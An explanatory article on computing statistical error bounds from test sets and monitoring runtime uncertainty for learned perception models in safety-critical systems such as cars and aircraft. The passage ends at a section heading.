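# Test-set error bounds and runtime uncertainty monitoring for learned models in safety constraints

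## What is being bounded, and when?

A learned model, such as a neural network that recognises traffic signs or pedestrians, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by an engineer. Such models make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that will cause them. When a machine that can hurt people depends on a learned model, its makers have to show that harmful mistakes are rare enough. Before release, they can run the model on test data and compute an upper limit on its error probability (a test-set bound). They can also have the machine estimate during operation how likely the current output is to be wrong, and act more cautiously when that probability is high (runtime uncertainty monitoring). Both methods produce a probability of error, but the first is for the model's outputs overall and the second is for a single output.

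### A car at a stop sign

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car that must stop at every stop sign and relies on a learned recogniser to find the signs. The recogniser receives a camera image and outputs whether the image contains a stop sign. The *safety constraint*, the condition the car must keep to be safe, is that it never crosses an intersection with a stop sign without stopping. Some constraints are inequalities. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), a car following another must keep the current distance at or above the safe distance. A learned model estimates how well the road grips the leading car's tyres, and the safe distance depends on that estimate.

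A *safety-related failure* is a wrong output of the kind that can break the constraint. The recogniser fails this way when it misses a real stop sign, because the car may then drive on. Reporting a sign that isn't there only makes the car stop unnecessarily. In the car-following case, the dangerous mistake is underestimating grip, because the calculation then underestimates how hard the leader can brake and makes the gap too short. An overestimate only makes the gap longer than necessary.

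A safety-related failure does not necessarily break a constraint. In the stop-sign example, the component around the recogniser can mark an output as possibly wrong, and the car then turns to a *fallback*: it slows down, asks the driver to take over, or switches to a less capable algorithm with a better safety record. Groß and colleagues' car falls back on the worst case, the highest grip the leader could have. Because a marked miss triggers a fallback, Kläs and colleagues count only an unmarked miss as a safety violation by the recogniser. Even an unmarked miss may not cause an accident, since the car may combine the recogniser's output with other information. For the stop-sign example, they set a target probability of less than 0.002, or 0.2%, that the recogniser misses a stop sign and nothing marks the output.

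An error probability is meaningful only for a stated population of inputs. The *application scope* defines that population. It is the set of conditions for which the developers intend the model, also called the operational design domain. In the example, the scope is public streets in Germany. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) is more exact about what a scope description must specify, and gives the example of all valid traffic signs in Germany as perceived by passenger cars in 2016. A *situation* is a part of the scope defined by observable conditions, such as fog at dusk.

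A *representative test set* is a collection of labelled inputs from the scope, in which each kind of input is as common as it will be in use. The developers must have kept these inputs out of training. The labels must also be correct, or the test will count some misses as successes. To bound the probability of a miss, the developers only need images that contain a stop sign.

### Two claims with the same number

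Before release, the developers may claim that the recogniser misses at most 0.2% of the stop signs in its scope. On the road, a monitor may report that the current output is wrong with probability at most 0.2%. The developers' claim is an average over the whole scope, fixed once, so it stays the same in sunshine and in fog, while the monitor's bound changes with the input.

Some invented numbers show how little either claim implies about the other. Count only images that contain a stop sign, so that both percentages refer to the same thing. Suppose that 1% of these images come from fog at dusk, where the recogniser misses 10% of the signs, and that it misses 0.05% everywhere else. The overall miss rate is

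0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15%, so the scope-wide claim is true. At noon in clear weather the per-output claim is true as well. In fog at dusk it is false by a factor of fifty. Now let fog at dusk supply 5% of the images and leave the recogniser alone. The overall rate rises to about 0.55% and the scope-wide claim becomes false, while the per-output claim remains true for any image from outside the fog.

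The overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates in the separate situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. A recogniser that misses at most 0.2% in every situation therefore also misses at most 0.2% overall, but a recogniser can meet that overall limit and still miss more than 0.2% in some situations.

A model's performance can differ greatly between situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran an object detector on a public set of driving images. The detector found about 65% of the 24,650 people in the full set, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people hardly affect the average, so someone who knew only the average would have no reason to slow down in the fog.

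The error probability that a monitor gives for a single output describes a group of inputs that the monitor cannot tell apart, such as all images taken in fog at dusk, because in any one image the recogniser has either missed the sign or it has not. A monitor that could also detect dirt on the lens would form smaller groups and might give a different probability for the same image. A single estimate cannot be checked against a single outcome, so, as Kläs points out, an evaluation has to collect many outputs and compare the estimates with the errors among them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that it is easy to rescale a neural network's scores so that they add up to one, but usually wrong to read the result as the chance of being right.

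The two percentages can also be percentages of different things. A miss rate is the percentage of stop signs that the recogniser misses. On the road, the car has only the recogniser's output, and the chance that a "no stop sign" output is wrong also depends on how common stop signs are. If one image in a hundred contains a stop sign and the recogniser misses 0.2% of stop signs, only about one "no stop sign" output in 50,000 is wrong. This figure is much lower than the miss rate because most images contain no stop sign. Anyone making a safety argument has to state which of these probabilities it limits.

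### Why deterministic software gets a probability

A finished recogniser normally gives the same output for the same image. Some software engineers once rejected probabilities altogether because of this kind of determinism. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall that some thirty years earlier, experts insisted that software fails systematically, so talk of its reliability was meaningless.

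Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, separates a fault from the failures it causes. A program that has failed on some input will fail on that input again until someone repairs it. When such an input will next occur depends on the program's surroundings and is not known beforehand. In the stop-sign case, the 0.2% is a limit on the chance that the next stop sign in front of the camera is one that the recogniser cannot handle. The randomness comes from which signs the car meets and in what light.

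The probability therefore depends on both the recogniser and its surroundings. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In the invented example above, extra fog more than tripled the miss rate of an unchanged recogniser.

Safety standards have been slow to apply this reasoning to software. According to Kläs and colleagues, existing standards set probability targets for a whole safety function, such as collision avoidance, but not for the software in it. They would set a target for learned components because these very probably still contain faults after development, and good methods exist for estimating how often those faults will show. Delseny and colleagues also want new standards, but they attribute part of the randomness to the learning itself, because small changes in the training data produce a different model. That is true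 and matters when comparing training methods, but once the developers have frozen the model, only the inputs still vary, so a test-set bound for that model has to account only for variation in the inputs.

### How often it fails, and how sure anyone is

A test set is a sample, so chance can make a poor recogniser look good. The *confidence level* of a bound is the share of repeated test campaigns in which the bound would be correct. At 99% confidence, up to one campaign in a hundred would produce a bound below the true error probability.

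*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 representative demands with no observed failures. Its assessors can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, half as many successes would support that claim with only 90% confidence, because there would be less evidence about the same system. Both figures assume that the test demands match real use and that the testers notice every failure. Doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence further, by an amount that is much harder to calculate.

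Bloomfield and colleagues worked out what leftover doubt can cost. Suppose an expert is willing to say only this much: with probability 1 − x, the failure probability is below y. In the worst case it sits right at y if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With y = 0.002, this comes to about 5.2% at 95% confidence and 0.21% at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues ask for in the stop-sign example. The comparison is rough because Bloomfield and colleagues mean a degree of belief, which is not the same as the success rate of a test procedure, and because hardly anyone would expect a recogniser that exceeds its bound to miss every sign. Still, a claim of 0.2% at 95% confidence leaves considerable room for the true rate to be higher.

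Runtime estimates raise the same issue. Groß and colleagues define the uncertainty of an output as one minus a lower limit on the probability that the output is correct. The evidence so far has to justify that limit at a stated confidence level, so high uncertainty can come from ignorance as well as from poor performance. Both apply to the 22 people in the fog, because the detector did badly there and the sample is too small to show how badly. An uncertainty of 100% means that nobody knows whether the output is correct, so it differs from a failure probability of 100%, which means that the output is certainly wrong.

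### Three sources of uncertainty

Kläs divides the uncertainty in a model's output by source, using a scheme from his work with Vollmer, also from 2018. They picture the sources as layers of an onion, each adding to the one inside it.

The innermost layer is *model fit*. Even on sharp, well-lit images from German streets, the recogniser will get some signs wrong because it only approximates the true relation between images and signs. Developers can measure these errors with an ordinary test on good data.

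*Input quality*, which Kläs calls data quality, covers the uncertainty that poor images add, such as those with low resolution, bad light or poor focus. It varies from one image to the next. A representative test set contains such images in the right proportion, so a test-set bound already includes their average effect. A monitor that measures brightness or resolution can detect when the car's current image is a poor one, which the bound cannot do.

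The outermost layer is *scope compliance*, the likelihood that the model is operating within its application scope. The car may leave that scope by crossing the border into France. The scope can also change while the car stays in Germany. Germany introduced, altered or dropped more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, and a test set from 2016 contains none of the new ones. Tests inside the scope give no error rate for inputs outside it. Checks during operation can catch some of these cases, and a satellite position is enough to detect a border crossing.

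### From reactor shutdown to road signs

Engineers asked how small an error probability testing can establish long before they used learned perception. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong. The natural measure for such a system is its probability of failure on demand. The paper concludes that testing could support only claims several orders of magnitude weaker than aircraft and railway systems required.

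This difficulty had by then arisen in practice at the British reactor Sizewell B. According to Bishop and colleagues, the plant's safety case originally required its protection software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and analysis of the program. Representative testing confirmed it with high confidence only after the reactor was licensed.

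Littlewood and Strigini also observed that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. This weakened the case for running several programs in parallel, but it is useful for a runtime monitor, provided that the hard inputs share something recognisable, as images taken in fog do. Research on learned perception has explored this possibility since about 2018. After the work on sources of uncertainty, Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper in 2019, a component outside the model that attaches an error estimate to each output. They demonstrated it on traffic sign recognition.

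## How is an error bound computed from a test set, and how much data does it need?

Suppose the developers of the stop-sign recogniser run it on 1,500 labelled images of stop signs and it misses none. They can then compute the highest miss rate that is still plausible. That rate is above zero, because a recogniser that misses one sign in a thousand would miss none in such a test more than a fifth of the time. The usual method, from a 1934 paper by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, needs only the number of test images, the number of misses and a confidence level.

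### From a count of misses to a bound

The method treats every test image as an independent draw from the application scope, with the same unknown probability p of a miss each time. The number of misses K in n images then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of at most k misses is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. This probability shrinks as p grows, since a worse recogniser is less likely to produce a good result.

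After a test, the developers know k but not p, so Clopper and Pearson's method uses k to compute an upper bound on p. It uses a small fixed probability α, which is 5% for a confidence level of 95%. The bound is the largest p at which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least α. The method excludes higher miss rates because they would make that probability smaller than α.

The bound falls below the true miss rate in at most a fraction α of test campaigns. Suppose a recogniser's true miss rate is p. The bound falls below p only if the test produces so few misses that the probability of that many or fewer is less than α. The total probability of all such low counts is therefore also less than α. This holds for any p and any test-set size n, so the guarantee also applies to small test sets.

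Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, checked this on a simulated four-legged robot. They counted a run as a failure if the robot's torso left its normal range of heights, and computed 1,000 bounds at 80% confidence, each from 100 new runs. At least 80% of the bounds held, as the theory requires.

If the recogniser misses nothing, only one term of the sum remains, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to α gives the bound

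p = 1 − α^(1/n),

and solving for the number of images gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p). For the stop-sign target of 0.002, this comes to 1,497 images at 95% confidence and 4,601 at the 99.99% that Kläs and colleagues ask for.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly −ln α divided by n. At 95% confidence, −ln α is almost exactly 3, so after n tests without a failure, the error probability is at most about 3/n (the "rule of three"). At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.99% it becomes 9.2.

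Raising the confidence level therefore takes much less extra data than lowering the error rate. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence makes a wrong bound 500 times less likely and takes about three times as many images. Making the permitted miss rate 500 times lower takes about 500 times as many images.

A recogniser has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass a test of the minimum size. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, half of what the target permits, gets through 1,497 images without a miss only 22% of the time, and through 4,601 images only 1% of the time. Even with a true miss rate of 0.02%, a tenth of the limit, it would fail the 4,601-image test more often than not. Developers who collect only the minimum number of images will probably reject a recogniser that is good enough.

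### Leaving room for failures

A larger test can tolerate some failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, worked out how much larger it has to be. They test controllers that a vendor has trained by trial and error and delivers as a black box. A simulated run counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete its task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. To show at 90% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, they need the following numbers of runs:

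| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The first failure adds the most runs, 32 on top of the original 45. A larger test can pass with an observed failure rate closer to the limit, so a developer whose controller is only slightly better than required needs a very large test to show it. In the stop-sign example, one miss likewise raises the minimum at 95% confidence from 1,497 images to about 2,370.

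Developers often want several bounds to hold at once, and the chances of error then add up. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of bounds. GS and colleagues did this for nine combinations of noise in a simulated car's sensors and controls. One controller failed in 4.60% of 10,000 runs without noise. If this had been the only bound, it would have been about 4.9%, just inside the limit. With α divided by nine, it was 5.10%, so they rejected the controller. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the same kind of correction for a learned perception component, to bound how often it reports each possible state when the system is in another.

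Vincent and colleagues point out that the correction is also necessary when someone tests several candidates and keeps the best, because the best result may be due to luck. With ten candidate recognisers, each would have to process 2,647 images without a miss instead of 1,497.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size chosen before anyone looks at the data, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by testing in steps and continuing only while the results look promising, which violates this condition. Suppose the testers stop after 45 runs if there has been no failure, and otherwise go on to 77, 105 and 132 runs, accepting the controller as soon as it meets the number in the table. A controller with a true failure rate just above 5% would pass the first check about 10% of the time, as intended. But it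 would pass at least one of the four checks about 20% of the time, so the real confidence is about 80%, not 90%. Ray and Thakkar instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once. Testers can then stop whenever they like, but the bound is somewhat wider.

### Other formulas

Many textbooks give a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. It takes the observed error rate r and adds a multiple of its standard error, which at 95% confidence gives

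r + 1.645 · √(r(1 − r)/n).

This formula is unreliable for rare errors. With no misses, r is zero and so is the bound, even after a single image. With one miss in 1,497 images, the formula gives 0.18% and the recogniser seems to meet its target, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.32%. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.2%, the formula's bound is too low whenever the test produces zero or one miss, which happens in about 20% of campaigns instead of the intended 5%. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are better approximations, but according to Vincent and colleagues they don't guarantee the stated confidence either. Some methods can improve on Clopper-Pearson, but only by adding a random draw to the calculation, so two people with the same data could report different bounds.

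*Hoeffding's inequality* errs in the opposite direction. It adds a fixed margin to the observed rate,

r + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

and holds for any independent outcomes within a known range. For a bound of 0.002 with no misses at 95% confidence, it requires 374,467 images, about 250 times as many as Clopper-Pearson. The margin has to cover the most variable case, in which half of the outputs are wrong, whereas outcomes vary very little when errors are rare. It also shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

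Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for quantities that are not simply right or wrong, such as the average size of an error in a grip estimate, but the bound still depends heavily on the range of possible values. GS and colleagues used it to find a guaranteed minimum for their controllers' average reward, where the reward is a score for how well a controller does its task. One controller averaged about 26 over 10,000 runs, but its guaranteed minimum was about −274 because the reward could in principle vary widely.

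### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods describe the failure probability with a probability distribution and update that distribution with the test results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts from the common uniform prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing. After k failures in n independent trials, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The upper bound is its 95th percentile, the value that the failure probability is below with 95% probability.

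The result is nearly the same as before. The Clopper-Pearson bound is also a point on a Beta distribution, with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and a uniform prior with no failures saves exactly one test. This is how many images each method needs for a bound of 0.002 if the recogniser misses none:

| Method | 95% confidence | 99.99% confidence | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1,497 | 4,601 | Independent outcomes with the same error probability |
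| Uniform prior | 1,496 | 4,600 | As above, and the prior has to be credible |
| Hoeffding | 374,467 | 1,151,293 | Independent outcomes within a known range |
| Normal approximation | 1 | 1 | Invalid for rare errors |

The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief. It also gives the chance that the recogniser misses the next stop sign, which is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,496 images without a miss, that is 0.067%. Bloomfield and colleagues' worst case gave 5.2% for someone with the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.2%. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 80 because the uniform prior implies detailed assumptions about how high the miss rate could be if it exceeds 0.2%, and few assessors could defend them.

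*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids inventing prior beliefs. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method then finds the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

In the stop-sign case, suppose the assessors believe with probability θ that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, perhaps because of how carefully the developers worked, and say nothing more. The most pessimistic prior places probability θ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above the 0.2% limit, where an unacceptable recogniser is hardest to expose. After n images without a miss, the probability that the recogniser meets the limit is then at least

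θ · 0.999^n / (θ · 0.999^n + (1 − θ) · 0.998^n).

If θ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 750 images, half as many as Clopper-Pearson needs. If θ is 50%, it takes about 2,940. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 7,000 images even with θ at 90%. The comparison with Clopper-Pearson is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things, but a moderately strong prior belief clearly doesn't help much. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise concludes that the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs, and that the approach does not solve every problem of assessing extremely reliable systems.

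*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists other uses of the method: claims that a program contains no faults, preliminary work on classifiers, and estimates of how far an assessment goes wrong if test outcomes are not independent. It also describes a scheme for releasing autonomous vehicles in stages. The early stages limit the risk while there is little evidence, and safe operation then justifies stronger predictions for the next stage.

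### From a safety target to a miss rate

The stop-sign example starts from a given target of 0.002. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a permitted miss rate for a neural network in an aircraft emergency braking system. The network detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted crew before they enter a restricted area.

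The pilots are the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system divided this allowance among the parts and allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the allowed probability for each sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.

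The network doesn't have to recognise the sign in every image. It receives 12 images during the time in which a warning would still help, a number that depends on the taxiing speed, the brakes and the pilot's reaction time. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, so it overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the system overlooks a sign with probability

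Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i from 7 to 12.

This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, which Pai rounds down to a requirement of 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough for a system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000, and a 10% miss rate is far easier to test.

For the size of the test set, Pai uses a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. The measured miss rate may differ from the true one by at most ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, except with a probability of 0.001. The number of samples is then at least

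n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²),

which comes to 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls this a pessimistic figure and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. At a miss rate near 10% that approximation works well, and it would need only about 7,000.

The bigger problem is getting from a miss rate per image to a miss rate per sign. Twelve consecutive images show the same sign in the same light and weather, so a network that misses the sign in one image will often miss it in the next. In an extreme case, the network misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and detects the rest in every image. Its miss rate per image is 10%, which the requirement permits, but the system overlooks 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

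Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which the developers must verify on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable, but Pai also argues that the requirements are a tolerable worst case, and the example above shows that they are not if misses cluster. The original requirement of at most one overlooked sign in 5,000 is the one that protects against clustering. To test it directly, the developers would count whole approaches to a sign instead of images. They would need 14,978 independent approaches without an overlooked sign for 95% confidence. This would require a lot of taxiing, but no assumption about how misses within one approach are related.

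### One failure in a billion

Some requirements are much stricter than these. The best-known one requires that catastrophic failure conditions in civil aircraft occur fewer than 10⁻⁹ times per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this limit reasonable. At that rate, a given system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can show by testing that a system meets this limit.

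By the rule of three, showing that a program fails in at most one run in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, as Ray and Thakkar calculate. A fast computer might complete that many runs of a small program, but testing a recogniser also requires a correct label for every image. At one second per label, one person would need about 95 years of nonstop work to label 3 billion images.

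Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic argument in terms of time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission needs a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

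A rate per hour is also a much stricter requirement than the same rate per output. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight control program that processes ten inputs per second must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵ to meet the target for a ten-hour mission.

Repairing each fault that testing reveals and predicting the program's reliability from the trend can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.08% as its programmers removed faults. They extended the trend to the level that a ten-hour mission requires and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

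Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come partly from another long period of running it. This concern is even greater for learned models, because retraining a recogniser to fix one miss can change its output on images it used to get right.

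Butler and Finelli say that testing can be feasible at these levels only if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. For a system that receives one input per day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, they calculate 1.3 years of testing. At one input per hour, testing takes 32 years. A camera-based recogniser processes several images per second, so testing it would take far longer.

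According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the strictest safety level, but also states that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

A mathematical proof can cover billions of inputs at once. Ray and Thakkar therefore suggest proving that a program works for most of its inputs and testing it only on the others. Suppose that the inputs not covered by a proof occur with a total probability of w, and that the program fails on a fraction q of them. Its overall failure probability is then w · q. To show at 95% confidence that this is at most τ, the testers need about

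3w / τ

runs without a failure, all on inputs from the unproved part. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, a target of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 million runs instead of 3 billion. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 runs are enough.

The tool, DiSE, divides the possible inputs into regions along the branches in the program's code. It then uses a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic statements, to determine whether every input in a region leads to a correct result. If the solver can determine this, the region needs no tests. Otherwise, DiSE either splits the region further or samples from it, whichever is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty more for the same effort.

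Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of the inputs in use. Ordinary testing would use more than 99% of its runs on inputs where the monitor cannot fail. DiSE proves with one query that the monitor is correct for inputs below 50, then samples only from the rest.

In the experiments, DiSE needed far fewer runs than plain sampling for some programs. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether the rate of an event was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs, however close the threshold was to the true rate. When the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true rate, plain sampling had not reached a decision after 200,000 runs. On 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE calculated the exact rate for 59. However, its result was more precise than plain sampling's for 64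 programs and less precise for 62, so DiSE is not better in general. The 126 programs came from a collection of 601, and Ray and Thakkar left out most of the others because DiSE didn't support them or took too long. The figures for 10⁻⁹ were calculated, not measured in an experiment.

Doing the same for a stop-sign recogniser would be hard. A proof needs an exact definition of a correct output, and nobody has a formula for whether an image contains a stop sign. The calculation also needs the exact probability of the unproved inputs. DiSE gets this from a known distribution over independent whole numbers. But neighbouring pixels in a camera image are strongly correlated, and nobody knows the distribution of street scenes.

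Solvers can prove more limited statements about neural networks, for example that no small change to a given image alters the output. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that such proofs scale poorly to large networks and inputs with many dimensions. The researchers instead estimate how likely a wrong output is within small regions of the input space, and weight each region by how often its inputs occur in use. This uses more information than a count of test errors, but each region's figure is an estimate, so the region still needs testing, which a proof would make unnecessary.

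For now, a tool like DiSE is better suited to the conventional code around a network, such as the rule in Pai's braking system that confirms a sign after six detections. The network would stay in the unproved part. As long as it can fail on almost any input, w is close to 1 and the number of tests needed hardly changes.

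## What makes a test-set bound invalid?

The confidence level of a test-set bound is correct only if the test images are independent of one another, nobody has used them to choose or improve the model, and the test set is representative of use. The Clopper-Pearson calculation does not test whether these conditions hold. Labelling errors and inputs outside the application scope can also make a bound misleading, and a safety argument has to allow for them separately.

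### Frames from the same video

Developers often take test images from video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical. In the 555 videos that *Pack and Detect* (2018) examined, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next. Misses therefore tend to cluster, as with the No Entry signs in Pai's braking system.

How strongly misses cluster depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) compares two causes of error in a car's estimate of an oncoming car's position. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface recurs in every frame. To account for persistent misses, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) proposes that tracking software treat each object as either detectable or undetectable, with either state possibly lasting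 for many frames.

The usual correction replaces the number of frames n with an *effective sample size*,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of frames in a track, which is the set of all frames that show the same sign. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tracks. When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the recogniser misses a sign in one frame, given that it missed the same sign in another.

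The formula comes from the variance of the number of misses. If each frame's outcome has variance v and any two frames of a track have covariance ρv, the number of misses in the track has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters.

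With 100,000 frames in tracks of 30 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is about 6,450. If the recogniser misses nothing, the 95% bound is 0.00046. Ignoring the dependence between frames would give 0.00003, which is far too low.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on questions about industrial maintenance, about 45 of them generated from each rule. A model that gets one question about a rule right usually gets the others right too, so ρ is about 0.9 and the design effect is about 40. The thousands of questions therefore give only about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

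Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to putting n_eff into the Clopper-Pearson formula. The design effect corrects a variance, whereas the formula expects a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model of the clustering itself, such as the beta-binomial, in which each track has its own miss rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For the 100,000 frames without a miss, the choice of model makes a considerable difference:

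| Assumption about misses within a track | 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00003 |
| ρ = 0.5, beta-binomial model | 0.00022 |
| ρ = 0.5, effective sample size | 0.00046 |
| The recogniser misses a sign in every frame or in none | 0.00090 |

In this example the shortcut is conservative. It corresponds to the most pessimistic case with ρ = 0.5, in which all the misses fall in a few tracks, about 15 in each.

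A test without misses contains no information about how misses cluster, so ρ has to come from other data. Without such data, the developers can assume the worst case and count each track as one trial, which gives the last row of the table. Even this is too optimistic if many tracks come from the same drive in the same weather, in which case each drive should count as one trial.

When a test has enough errors, developers can also resample whole videos. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) does this for 27,000 trials of models that predict what happens next in a video. It draws videos at random with replacement, keeps all trials from a video together, and recalculates the score for each draw. The spread of the scores gives the interval. This method doesn't work when a test has no misses, because every draw then has a miss rate of zero.

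Published results often don't include enough information to make any correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for the language model Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to a harmful response. This gives a rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model tests that run in sequence. A system fails with probability x, and a failure is followed by another with probability λ. The probability of n successes in a row is

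(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − x)^n. If λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and meeting the stop-sign target takes about 15,000 tests without a failure instead of 1,497. If λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − x for any n.

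In this extreme case, a system with x = 1% and λ = 1 passes all 4,601 tests with probability 99%, but a much better system, with independent failures at a rate of 0.05%, passes them all with probability only 10%. A clean test is therefore evidence for the worse system. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that successful tests can for this reason eventually reduce an assessor's confidence, and that a clean test sometimes justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to account for doubts about independence, with assessors stating how likely they think it is that failures cluster.

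λ = 1 is mainly a warning, because it is hard to believe that a recogniser's failures never end. In practice, collecting more signs helps more than collecting more frames. Doubling the frame rate in the earlier example gives 200,000 frames in tracks of 60, but with ρ unchanged the effective sample size grows only from about 6,450 to 6,560. With the same 3,333 tracks, it cannot exceed 3,333/ρ, or about 6,670.

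### Choosing and repairing with the same images

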